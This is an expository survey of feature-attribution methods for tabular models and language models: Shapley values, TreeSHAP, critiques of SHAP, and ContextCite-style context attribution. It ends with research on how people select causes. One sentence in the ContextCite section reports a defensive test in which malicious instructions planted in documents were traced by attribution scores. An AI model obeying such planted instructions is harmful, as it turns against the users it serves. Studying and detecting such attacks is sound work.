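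The Shapley value replaces LIME's adjustable weights with fixed ones. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Applied to features, it is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain feature i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set S. The first is the probability that, if all d features arrive in random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

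These weights produce the shares in the example of Lipton's beetles, whose long wings require the right temperature and either of two mutations. The three features can be added in six orders. Temperature makes the difference in the four orders where at least one mutation comes before it, so its share is ⅔. Each mutation makes the difference in only one order, where it comes second, right after temperature, so its share is ⅙.

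For the lender's two rules, the methods give the guarantor and the house these scores:

| Method | Strict rule (both needed) | Lenient rule (either enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 60, 60 | 0, 0 |
| LIME, w = 0.1 | 55, 55 | 5, 5 |
| LIME, w = 1 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30 | 30, 30 |

The Shapley values are the same under both rules and add up to the 60 points. An applicant who is about to sell the house would want to know which rule applies, but cannot learn this from the scores.

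### Why four axioms leave only one answer

The argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method of dividing the credit that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and dummy for every value function. Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms with the same names, but here they apply to v. Completeness requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features that make the same difference to the value of every set containing neither, and dummy requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes a set's value.

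Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof. They start with a value function that, like the strict rule, is all-or-nothing. It equals 1 when every feature in some group T is present and 0 otherwise. By the dummy axiom, every feature outside T gets zero. By symmetry and completeness, each member of T gets an equal share, 1/|T|. Once the baseline's output has been subtracted, any value function is a weighted sum of such functions, so by linearity its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the lenient rule is 60 points for a guarantor, plus 60 for a house, minus 60 for having both. The guarantor gets all of the first term and half of the last, so its score is 60 − 30 = 30.

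The proof takes v as given, so it does not help in choosing v. Lundberg and Lee therefore state their version of the result for a fixed way of making features absent. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) lists several value functions in use, including some that measure the accuracy of predictions instead of the prediction itself. Each produces its own Shapley values, all of which satisfy the axioms. The axioms also apply to v and not directly to the model. A feature that the model ignores can still change a conditional value function, as lifting ability did for the removals company, and in that case the dummy axiom does not require the feature's score to be zero.

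### What the exact value costs

The formula needs v(S) for all 2^d sets of features, which is 64 sets for a loan model with six features, about a million for 20 features and about 10³⁰ for 100. If v averages over 100 reference inputs, each set takes 100 runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

The simplest way to estimate the scores is to draw random orders of the features and average the change in the model's output when each feature is added. The estimate is right on average, but halving its typical error takes four times as many orders.

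KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, fits an additive model as LIME does. They proved that the regression gives exactly the Shapley values if it covers every set of features, with the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. LIME favours copies close to the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives equal weight to sets that are nearly full and nearly empty. The weight is infinite for the full and empty sets, which forces g to match the output and the baseline exactly. In practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of sets. Each run of the model helps to estimate every score, so it needs fewer runs than drawing random orders and estimating each feature separately.

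Practitioners improved KernelSHAP by evaluating each set together with its complement, the features it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains why this helps. It proves that the scores depend only on the differences v(S) − v(N without S), so anything a set and its complement have in common cancels out. *PolySHAP* (2026) shows that sampling sets in pairs like this is equivalent to adding a term for every pair of features to the regression.

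Other recent estimators learn a model of the value function. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) uses decision trees, because their scores are quick to compute exactly. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and chooses which sets to evaluate as it goes.

A single run of an estimator usually does not show how large its error is. For small neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds guaranteed to contain the exact score. On three data sets, KernelSHAP was much faster per run but could not match this accuracy, even with the largest samples that fitted in memory. When two scores are close, bounds are useful to a lender who must name the largest reason for a refusal.

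### Exact scores for decision trees

The structure of decision trees makes the exact calculation feasible. Before anyone used it this way, a common shortcut was the Saabas method, which follows the input down the tree and credits each change in the expected output to the feature tested at that point. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, found a serious flaw in this method.

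Their model A gives a patient a score of 80 for having both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. Model B adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough, so the cough matters more. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Model A tests for fever first and model B for cough first, which gives these scores for a patient with both symptoms:

| Method | Model A: fever, cough | Model B: fever, cough |
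|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| Shapley value | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

With the Saabas method, the score for the cough falls from 40 to 25 although its effect has grown. The method uses only the order in which the tree tests the features. The Shapley value has a property called consistency, which means that if the effect of adding a feature to every set of other features stays the same or grows, the feature's score cannot fall.

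TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values without listing the sets. To find v(S), it follows the input's branch wherever the tree tests a feature in S. Where the tree tests an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training data. It handles all the sets in one pass down the tree by recording what proportion of them would reach each leaf. It keeps a separate record for each size of set because the Shapley weights depend on size. At each leaf, it calculates how much each feature on the path affected the chance of reaching that leaf and multiplies this by the leaf's output. By linearity, a feature's score for a model with many trees is the sum of its scores for each tree.

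For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, and a model with d features, Tree SHAP reduces the number of steps from the order of T·L·2^d to T·L·D². Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) gives a faster way to compute the sum. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when every other feature is present with probability p, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. Under the lender's strict rule, the guarantor's effect is 60p, which averages 30. Calculating the effect at eight fixed values of p was enough to match the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The program ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, and it has replaced TreeSHAP in the widely used XGBoost library.

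This version of TreeSHAP is fast, but it can give different explanations for two trees with identical outputs, a weakness that Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lender grants loans only to applicants with a steady job and a clean record. In the training data, 40% of applicants have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only the job, and 10% have only the record. A successful applicant's output is 1 and the average is 0.4. If the tree tests the job first, the job gets 0.45 and the record gets 0.15. If it tests the record first, the scores are swapped. Both the marginal and the conditional value functions give each feature 0.3. TreeSHAP can use the marginal one if the practitioner supplies reference inputs, though the calculation takes longer.

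### A tree whose deciding feature scores zero

Attributions can be computed exactly and still not make sense. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) describe a tree with two features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. Otherwise it depends on feature 2, with f(0, 0) = −½ and f(0, 1) = 3/2. They explain the output at (1, 1), treating all four inputs as equally likely.

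| Features known | Possible outputs | Average, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −½, 3/2, 1, 1 | ¾ |
| Feature 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 3/2, 1 | 5/4 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each feature arrives first in half of the orders and second in the other half:

φ₁ = ½(1 − ¾) + ½(1 − 5/4) = ⅛ − ⅛ = 0

φ₂ = ½(5/4 − ¾) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼

When feature 1 is 1, the output is the same whatever the value of feature 2, yet feature 2 gets all the credit.

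Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of features whose values guarantee the output. They call scores misleading if a relevant feature gets a zero score or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), an early statement of the criticism, concluded that people should expect the scores to mislead decision makers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), an overview of this work, gives examples with smooth outputs as well as trees, and calls for a reassessment of the most significant findings that rest on the SHAP software.

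The natural reply is that the scores describe how the expected output shifts, on average, as the features become known. Learning that feature 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4 if feature 1 is still unknown. Learning about feature 1 raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other. More generally, Raskutti and colleagues point out that the dummy axiom gives a zero score to any feature with no effect, but a feature with a zero score may still have effects that cancel. They add that nobody has established how often this happens in practice.

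In a related defence, Enouen and Liu correctly point out that a zero score for one input does not mean the model never uses the feature. This does not answer the objection here, which is about what determined the output at (1, 1).

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the "different question" reply and finds no meaning the scores might have that would not mislead people. It also points out that earlier advocates justified Shapley values by saying that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a score of zero. This seems a fair complaint about how people have promoted the scores. But the mathematics guarantees a zero only for a feature that never changes v, and feature 2 changes v when feature 1 is absent.

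It helps to undo the averaging. By the result of Merrick and Taly, the scores are averages over comparisons with individual inputs, and the four comparisons here are quite different:

| Compared with | Output there | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −½ | +½ | +1 |
| (0, 1) | 3/2 | −½ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | ¾ | 0 | ¼ |

If the question is "why 1 rather than 3/2?", the foil is (0, 1) and feature 1 correctly gets all the credit. Feature 1's score becomes zero only when the practitioner averages this comparison with one that gives it a score of the opposite sign. Choosing a single foil can still produce misleading scores, however. With (0, 0) as the foil, feature 2 gets twice the score of feature 1, although switching feature 1 alone would have produced the output.

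The zero is also something of a coincidence. If a and b are the outputs at (0, 0) and (0, 1), the formulas become φ₁ = (4 − a − 3b)/8 and φ₂ = (b − a)/8. Feature 1 gets exactly zero only when a + 3b = 4, but feature 2 gets some credit whenever a and b differ, that is, whenever it affects the output on the other branch of the tree. Features that could not have changed this particular output are therefore likely to get credit much more often than the deciding feature gets zero.

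### A score based on guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Their corrected version is

vₐ(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the output, and 0 otherwise

In the example, vₐ is 1 for {1} and {1, 2}, and 0 for {2} and the empty set, so feature 1 gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They prove that, with this value function, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The method also works for outputs without a numerical order, such as names of species. For numerical outputs, the practitioner chooses how large a change must be to count.

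The corrected scores are closer to what a person would say about this tree, but they are never negative, and they add up to 1 instead of to a difference in the output. They therefore cannot show that a feature counted against an applicant, or by how many points. A guarantee must also hold for every possible value of the other features, including combinations that never occur in real data.

Checking for guarantees is also hard. Létoffé and colleagues show that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, even for some models whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Their program nuSHAP therefore estimates the scores from random feature orders. For complex models, it checks each guarantee only against a sample of inputs, so the guarantee may fail on inputs outside the sample.

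They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, below 0.25 for several other models, and 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. The choice of value function therefore matters a great deal in practice, but we cannot tell from the overlap which ranking is better, since the two programs measure different things.

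A correction that takes less computation replaces the model's output with 1 if it is the same as for the explained input and 0 if it is not, then computes ordinary Shapley values. In the example, this gives ½ to feature 1 and 0 to feature 2. On six small trees, each with 16 or 24 possible inputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for between 4 and 15 inputs per tree, and the modified version never did. Létoffé and colleagues warn that the correction can still fail, because misleading scores also occur in models with only two outputs.

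### Credit for features that act together

The proof of uniqueness also shows what Shapley values do with interactions. Any value function is a sum of effects m(S), one for each set of features, where m(S) is what the features in S add jointly, beyond the effects of all the smaller sets inside S. Each feature's score is

φᵢ = Σ m(S)/|S|

summed over the sets that contain feature i. Enouen and Liu recommend this as the more intuitive definition. Each joint effect is divided equally among the features that produce it.

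Under the lender's strict rule, the guarantor and the house add nothing separately and 60 points jointly. Under the lenient rule, each adds 60 separately and their joint effect is −60, because the second form of security earns nothing extra. Dividing the joint effect equally gives each of them 30 points under either rule. In the tree above, feature 1 has a separate effect of ¼, feature 2 has one of ½, and their joint effect is −½. Feature 1's share of the joint effect is −¼, which cancels its separate effect and leaves it with an attribution of zero.

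An interaction index reports joint effects instead of dividing them up. Lundberg and colleagues define SHAP interaction values, which are a table with a row and a column for every feature. For two features, the quantity of interest is

v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

With more features, the index averages this quantity over the sets of other features that might already be present. The remainder of each feature's Shapley value is its main effect. For the applicant with a guarantor and a house, the interaction is +60 under the strict rule and −60 under the lenient one. A practitioner who sees the negative sign can tell the applicant that either form of security would have been enough.

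The sign has this meaning only if the interaction comes from the model. With a conditional value function, the interaction may come from correlations in the data. Suppose a model adds two features that always equal each other and average 0. At (1, 1), knowing either feature is enough to know that the output is 2, so each has a separate effect of 2 and their interaction is −2. Enouen and Liu prove that neither Shapley values nor the usual interaction indices can separate the two sources.

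When three or more features act together, methods can report the effect in terms of pairs in several ways. For f = x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the Shapley–Taylor index gives ⅓ to each pair and nothing to single features. SHAP interaction values give ½ to each pair and −⅙ to each single feature, so the total is still 1. No feature in this model ever lowers the output, so a reader could easily misunderstand the negative numbers.

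Interaction indices also make the explanation longer. Six features have 15 pairs, and 100 features have 4,950. To test whether a practitioner needs these indices, Enouen and Liu suggest training a model that only adds up separate effects of single features and comparing its accuracy with the original model's. If the accuracies are similar, Shapley values are probably safe to use on that data set. Additive models, or models that add terms for pairs, often do well enough on tabular data. On photographs of birds, Enouen and Liu found a large gap in accuracy, which suggests that a list of separate scores leaves out much of what an image classifier does.

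## Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

A loan model produces one score per applicant, but a language model produces an answer through a series of predictions. It generates a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and uses the longer text to generate the next one. Each token of the answer is therefore an output that then becomes an input, so the question "why did the model give this answer?" can mean several things.

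Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of the credit goes to "black". Both attributions are correct, but someone checking the translation wants the second.

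Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure the first kind of attribution in the open model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen calls the mistake of concluding from such a result that the prompt hardly mattered the "self-attribution fallacy". For example, a developer tracing an invented fact in a summary may find that the summary's own preceding words have the highest scores. The developer might then try to fix how the model generates text, when the problem is a confusing sentence in the source document.

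### The unit, the target and the way to remove text

The practitioner first has to decide what counts as a feature. Scores for single tokens are hard to read when a prompt has thousands of tokens. A sentence usually makes a complete claim, and a retrieved document is a sensible unit for a reader who only wants to know which document to check. Larger units need fewer runs of the model, but they hide which part of the unit mattered.

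The target can be one word, one sentence or the whole answer. The log-probability of an answer y₁ … y_T is a sum over its tokens:

log p(answer | prompt) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

To explain one sentence, the practitioner adds up only that sentence's terms. After altering the prompt, the program usually feeds the original answer back in and records the probability of each token, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes, instead of generating a new answer. This gives one number that is comparable across prompts, but it depends on the answer's exact wording. If an altered prompt makes "twenty-five dollars" more likely than "25 dollars", the score changes although the meaning does not. Generating new answers and comparing their meanings avoids this problem but introduces more random variation.

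A program can remove text by deleting a sentence, replacing it with neutral markers, or having another model write a plausible substitute. Deletion is the simplest method, but it can change what the remaining text means, for instance by removing the noun that a later "it" refers to.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced the problem of context attribution, which means finding the parts of the supplied text that led a model to make a particular statement. Their method has five steps:

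1. Divide the text into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make random copies of the prompt, each of which keeps any given source with probability ½. The question always stays.
3. For each copy, compute the probability p of the original statement, given the answer up to that point.
4. Convert p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and therefore suit a linear fit better.
5. Fit an additive model with the lasso. Its weights are the scores.

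This is essentially LIME with every copy counted equally. Suppose a borrower asks a lender's chatbot what a late payment costs, and the prompt contains three sources:

- **A, fee schedule:** "A late payment costs 25 dollars."
- **B, help page:** "If you pay late, we add 25 dollars to your balance."
- **C, notice:** "Our branches open at nine."

The chatbot answers "25 dollars", and the target is the token "25". With three sources there are only eight possible copies, for which the model might give these invented probabilities:

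| Sources kept | Probability of "25" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.985 | 4.2 |
| A, B | 0.982 | 4.0 |
| A, C | 0.961 | 3.2 |
| B, C | 0.900 | 2.2 |
| A | 0.953 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.881 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.057 | −2.8 |
| None | 0.047 | −3.0 |

An ordinary linear fit to all eight copies gives each source a weight equal to the average log-odds with the source minus the average without it. The weight is 3.6 − (−0.4) = 4.0 for A, 3.0 for B and 0.2 for C. The lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, which depends on a setting, and stops at zero. If the amount is 0.5, the final scores are 3.5, 2.5 and 0, so the explanation leaves out C, the notice.

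The fee schedule and the help page can replace each other, like the guarantor and the house under the lender's lenient rule, so occlusion would have made each look unimportant. ContextCite gives both high scores, but these do not correctly predict the effect of deleting only the fee schedule. The unshrunk fit predicts that the log-odds will fall by 4.0, but they actually fall by 2.0.

The scores also don't show how the network arrived at "25". It may have copied the number from the fee schedule, favoured a number that appeared twice, or retrieved a fee learned in training in response to the schedule. Any of these could produce the same table. A researcher would have to examine or change signals inside the network to tell them apart. A borrower who expected a fee of 35 dollars would also need scores for a different target, the contrast between "25" and "35".

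Real prompts have too many sources to try every combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show an example with 98 sentences in which 32 copies of the prompt, each with randomly chosen sentences removed, were enough because two sentences accounted for most of the answer. They found that typically, even in long texts, only a few sentences changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed. A short explanation of a generated statement may therefore leave out little.

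The method was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 copies of the prompt, it matched or beat four alternatives: removing one sentence at a time, gradient size, similarity of meaning, and attention weights, which measure how strongly the network links one token to another. Attention weights did almost as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. Removing one sentence at a time finds the most influential single sentence by definition, but it requires running the model once per sentence. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces that computation by, for example, using a smaller model to discard unlikely sources first.

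A source can cause a statement without supporting it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence causes the error, but a search for supporting evidence may find nothing. The citations that many chatbots write are meant to show support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this difference to check answers. They gave Llama-3-8B only the highest-scoring sources and asked whether those sources supported its answer, which predicted correctness better than asking the same question with the full text. They also planted malicious instructions in documents, and when these changed the answer, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time.

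### When the model already knows the answer

If the chatbot had learned the lender's fee in training, it might answer "25" with high probability even without any sources. All three scores would then be close to zero. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a reader cannot tell these scores from those of an irrelevant passage.

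One study compared models before and after extra training on text that overlapped with the prompts. For Llama 3 8B, each of four attribution methods produced rankings before and after this training that overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. The study also included 1,987 new cybersecurity questions, each with three passages from the training text and three from text the model had not seen. None of the methods' scores reliably separated the two kinds of passage.

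Whether these attributions are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on the question. If someone asks whether the model would have given the same answer without the passage, a score near zero is correct, and by Lipton's difference condition the passage does not explain the answer. It is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of support and discard a document that a reader needs to check the answer. Practitioners can guard against this by also reporting the answer's probability when the model is given no sources.

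### Tracing influence through written reasoning

Current models often write out intermediate steps before answering, which creates a problem for methods that hold earlier text fixed. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 boxes. Each box holds 4 pens. She gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 5 = 7". Once the model has written 12, deleting the first two sentences of the prompt may barely affect the final line. A direct attribution of that line would credit only the third sentence.

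Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It first uses an ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, including generated ones. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each sentence's scores sum to 1. Then it passes the credit assigned to generated sentences back to the prompt.

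With invented scores for the pens, the first generated line might depend equally on prompt sentences 1 and 2. The final line might get 0.6 of its credit from the first line and 0.4 from prompt sentence 3. CAGE divides the 0.6 equally between sentences 1 and 2, so the three prompt sentences end up with 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For longer reasoning, let A be the matrix of direct scores, in which Aᵢⱼ is the share of sentence i's credit that goes to sentence j. The total influence is

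Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, A² covers paths with one sentence in between, A³ covers paths with two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying attribution methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. For arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured coverage, the proportion of necessary sentences whose score was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. These are the results for two of the underlying methods, with direct attribution first and CAGE second:

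| Underlying method | Llama 3 3B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sentences | 0.237 → 0.420 | 0.262 → 0.437 | 0.191 → 0.442 | 0.230 → 0.425 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.551 → 0.635 | 0.160 → 0.151 | 0.382 → 0.414 | 0.582 → 0.580 |

The gains are large where direct attribution did badly, but direct Integrated Gradients had better coverage than removal-based CAGE on two of the models. The coverage measure also favours methods that spread credit evenly, though the sentences of a problem may not matter equally to the model.

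Walker and Ewetz also deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. CAGE did better in all 40 comparisons on the arithmetic problems, by 16% on average. For the two larger models, it also did better in all 40 comparisons on multi-step questions and on a task of repeating facts from the prompt, by 11% on average.

CAGE's simplifications limit how people can use its scores. A sentence that counted against the answer gets no negative score. The prompt's scores for each generated sentence always add up to 1, even if the model mostly relied on what it learned in training. Walker and Ewetz present the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence. It connects pieces of text, not steps in the network's computation, and a model may write "3 × 4 = 12" but compute the final number in some other way.

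### Models that return only text

ContextCite and CAGE need the probability of a chosen piece of text, which many commercial services do not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate program, ESCI, on a model's prompts and answers. One network learns to distinguish real pairs of prompt and answer from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick a small set of prompt sentences so that the first network rates them as fitting the target sentence and the remaining prompt sentences as not fitting it.

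Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the model being explained, but each explanation afterward takes none. The version of LIME used for comparison needs about 1,000 queries per prompt of typical length, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after about 20 prompts.

To test ESCI, Rezaee and colleagues had models write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well a target sentence was preserved when the model saw only the selected facts, then subtracted how well it was preserved when the model saw only the others, so a larger difference is better. They measured preservation by whether a newly written biography still implied the sentence, and separately by the probability of the sentence's exact words.

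| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: meaning | Llama-3.1-8B: exact words | Gemma-2-9B: meaning | Gemma-2-9B: exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.725 | 0.180 | 0.725 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.421 | 0.250 | 0.421 |
| The model's own selection | 0.066 | −0.147 | 0.289 | 0.014 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.180 | −0.283 | −0.130 |

Rezaee and colleagues treat meaning as the main standard, and on that measure ESCI came close to LIME with much less computation per explanation. But looking for shared words, which requires no knowledge of the model, did far better on the other two measures, exact words and sentence similarity. Gemma's own choice of facts scored higher than ESCI on meaning. The biographies mostly restate the facts supplied, which makes string matching easy, so they may not show what ESCI could add on harder tasks.

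ESCI learns which prompts and answers usually go together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as observational rather than causal. ESCI could therefore credit a sentence that usually matters but made no difference to the answer being explained. One of their examples also shows the effect of leaving the foil unstated. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six" and added "Explain like I'm five". GPT-4o-mini answered with a story about a box of cookies. ESCI gave the request for a simple explanation a score of 0.82, while two language models asked to score the sentences gave the question 0.70 and 0.80. The question explains why the answer was about "half a dozen" rather than something else, and the request explains why it mentioned cookies rather than quoting a dictionary.

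### Training a model so that removal makes sense

A prompt with missing sentences may be an off-distribution input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that developers should solve this problem during training. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** The scores predict the effect of an intervention, such as hiding a word. If the logit really changes by Δ and the scores predict a change of Δ̂, then |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where ξ is a stated tolerance.
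- **Validity:** The intervention is of a kind that the model met in training.

Scores could satisfy the first condition without the second by correctly predicting how a model reacts to meaningless input.

The team, at the company Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. They replaced random tokens with a mask symbol and trained the model to restore them. The symbol therefore came to represent a missing word, which makes it a natural baseline. The model also passes its predictions through more than 33,000 labelled concepts and others it learned without labels. Each logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder, so removing one contribution from that sum changes the logit by exactly that amount.

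The case for the prompt-word scores is less complete. Hiding a word is a valid intervention for this model, but Madsen and colleagues compute the scores with Integrated Gradients, which follows a path through blends of the mask and the word. Training covered the mask and the word but not the blends. Completeness does not ensure that each score predicts the effect of hiding one word. The four interpretability measures the team tracked all concern concepts, so they do not test whether prompt-word scores agree with the effects of hiding words. A practitioner who needs this agreement for single words could use occlusion with the mask symbol instead.

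Nguyen, who worked on Steerling-8B, found that the model's Integrated Gradients scores came closer to completeness as the number of steps increased. The method was unreliable on OLMoE, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, because the choice of subnetworks can change along the path. Keeping that choice fixed reduced the error substantially.

Steerling-8B is weaker than most of the models it was compared with. It averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, against 48.2% for Llama 2 7B, 60.0% for Llama 3 8B and 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Its average was about 11% below the mean of six comparable models. Once every model had been trained to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, about 26% below the mean of five others. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, so these figures do not isolate the effect of interpretability on performance.

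In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without the concepts and found a small penalty that did not grow with scale. This comparison does not measure the effect of training with masks, which caused problems in the full model. As the team gradually increased the proportion of hidden tokens towards 80%, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall halfway through training and ended at 29.8%. A further 150 billion tokens of training, with a more even range of masking and better data, raised the score to 46.4%.

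## How people pick out causes, and whether attribution scores agree

If psychologists can work out which of an event's many causes people name, a practitioner can check whether those causes also get the largest attribution scores.

The classic example of causal selection is a match. When Mary strikes a match, it lights only because she strikes it, the match is dry and the room contains oxygen. Yet, as *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* (2021) points out, people say that the striking caused the match to light and treat the rest as background conditions. People select causes this way in both everyday life and science.

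### Why people name the match and not the oxygen

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that nothing justifies singling out one condition as the cause of an event. For him the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and people pick one for reasons that have more to do with the conversation than with the event. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré disagreed in *Causation in the Law*. Courts regularly have to single out causes, and Hart and Honoré found principles behind how they do it. People pick out voluntary human acts and conditions that are abnormal in the circumstances. Oxygen is normal in a house, so nobody blames it for a house fire. But if oxygen gets into a factory process that is supposed to be kept free of it and a fire starts, people could reasonably say that oxygen caused the fire.

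Germund Hesslow argued in the 1980s that people explain why one thing differs from others of its kind, so a condition they all share cannot be the answer. A lit match differs from the matches still in the box because Mary struck it. Oxygen surrounds all of them, so it doesn't explain the difference. This is close to explaining why a fact holds rather than some alternative, or foil.

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe (2009) kept the idea that people cite the abnormal condition, but widened what counts as abnormal. An event can be abnormal because it is rare, breaks a moral or legal rule, or involves something not working as it should. If one driver runs a red light and hits another car at a crossroads, the crash required both drivers to be there, but people say the driver who ran the light caused it.

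Quillien and Lucas (2024), in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, describe an earlier experiment that counts against the idea that people simply want to blame the rule-breaker. A computer has a fault that deletes some emails if anyone logs in, and two employees log in at the same moment, only one of them with permission. People considered the employee with permission more of a cause, which is the opposite of what a wish to blame would produce. The preference for abnormal causes seems to reverse when either cause would have been enough, and a good theory has to explain both patterns.

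### Causes that hold in other circumstances

One explanation is that people pick out certain causes because knowing them helps predict or prevent similar events. *When do we think that X caused Y?* (Quillien, 2020) builds on the proposal that people look for "portable" causes, which would reliably produce the outcome in many other circumstances. Striking a match in a forest can start a fire in a wide range of conditions. Oxygen is a less portable cause, because it is always present in the forest and fires are rare.

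If we imagine removing one cause of a forest fire at a time, the match and the oxygen come out equal, because the fire needed both. Occlusion would score them equally for the same reason. To see which cause is more portable, we also have to vary the other circumstances. Oxygen makes no difference in a forest where nobody strikes a match, whereas almost any forest where somebody does strike one has the oxygen a fire needs.

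The same idea may explain why people favour intentional causes. Quillien and Lucas give the example of a boy who breaks a vase by kicking a ball. Had the vase stood a little further to the left, he would have adjusted his aim if he meant to break it, but the vase would probably have survived if the kick was an accident. The kick and the breakage therefore occur together in more of the imagined cases when the boy acts on purpose.

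### Two formulas for causal selection

Psychologists test these ideas with games of chance, where the rule and the probabilities are known exactly. In one game, a player called Joe draws a ball from each of two boxes. One ball in ten in the left box is green, and four in ten in the right box are blue. Joe wins a dollar if he draws both a green ball and a blue ball under a strict rule, or at least one of them under a lenient rule. He draws both and wins, and the psychologists ask people how far the green ball caused his win.

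Two leading models assume that people answer by imagining other ways the round could have gone. The necessity-sufficiency model, which Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe proposed in 2017, gives a cause C of an outcome E the strength

K = (1 − p) · N + p · S

Here p is the probability that C happens in an imagined round. N, for necessity, is 1 if E would not have happened without C, all else being equal, and 0 otherwise. S, for sufficiency, is the probability that adding C would produce E in a round where neither had happened. The model therefore mostly measures necessity when C is rare and sufficiency when C is common.

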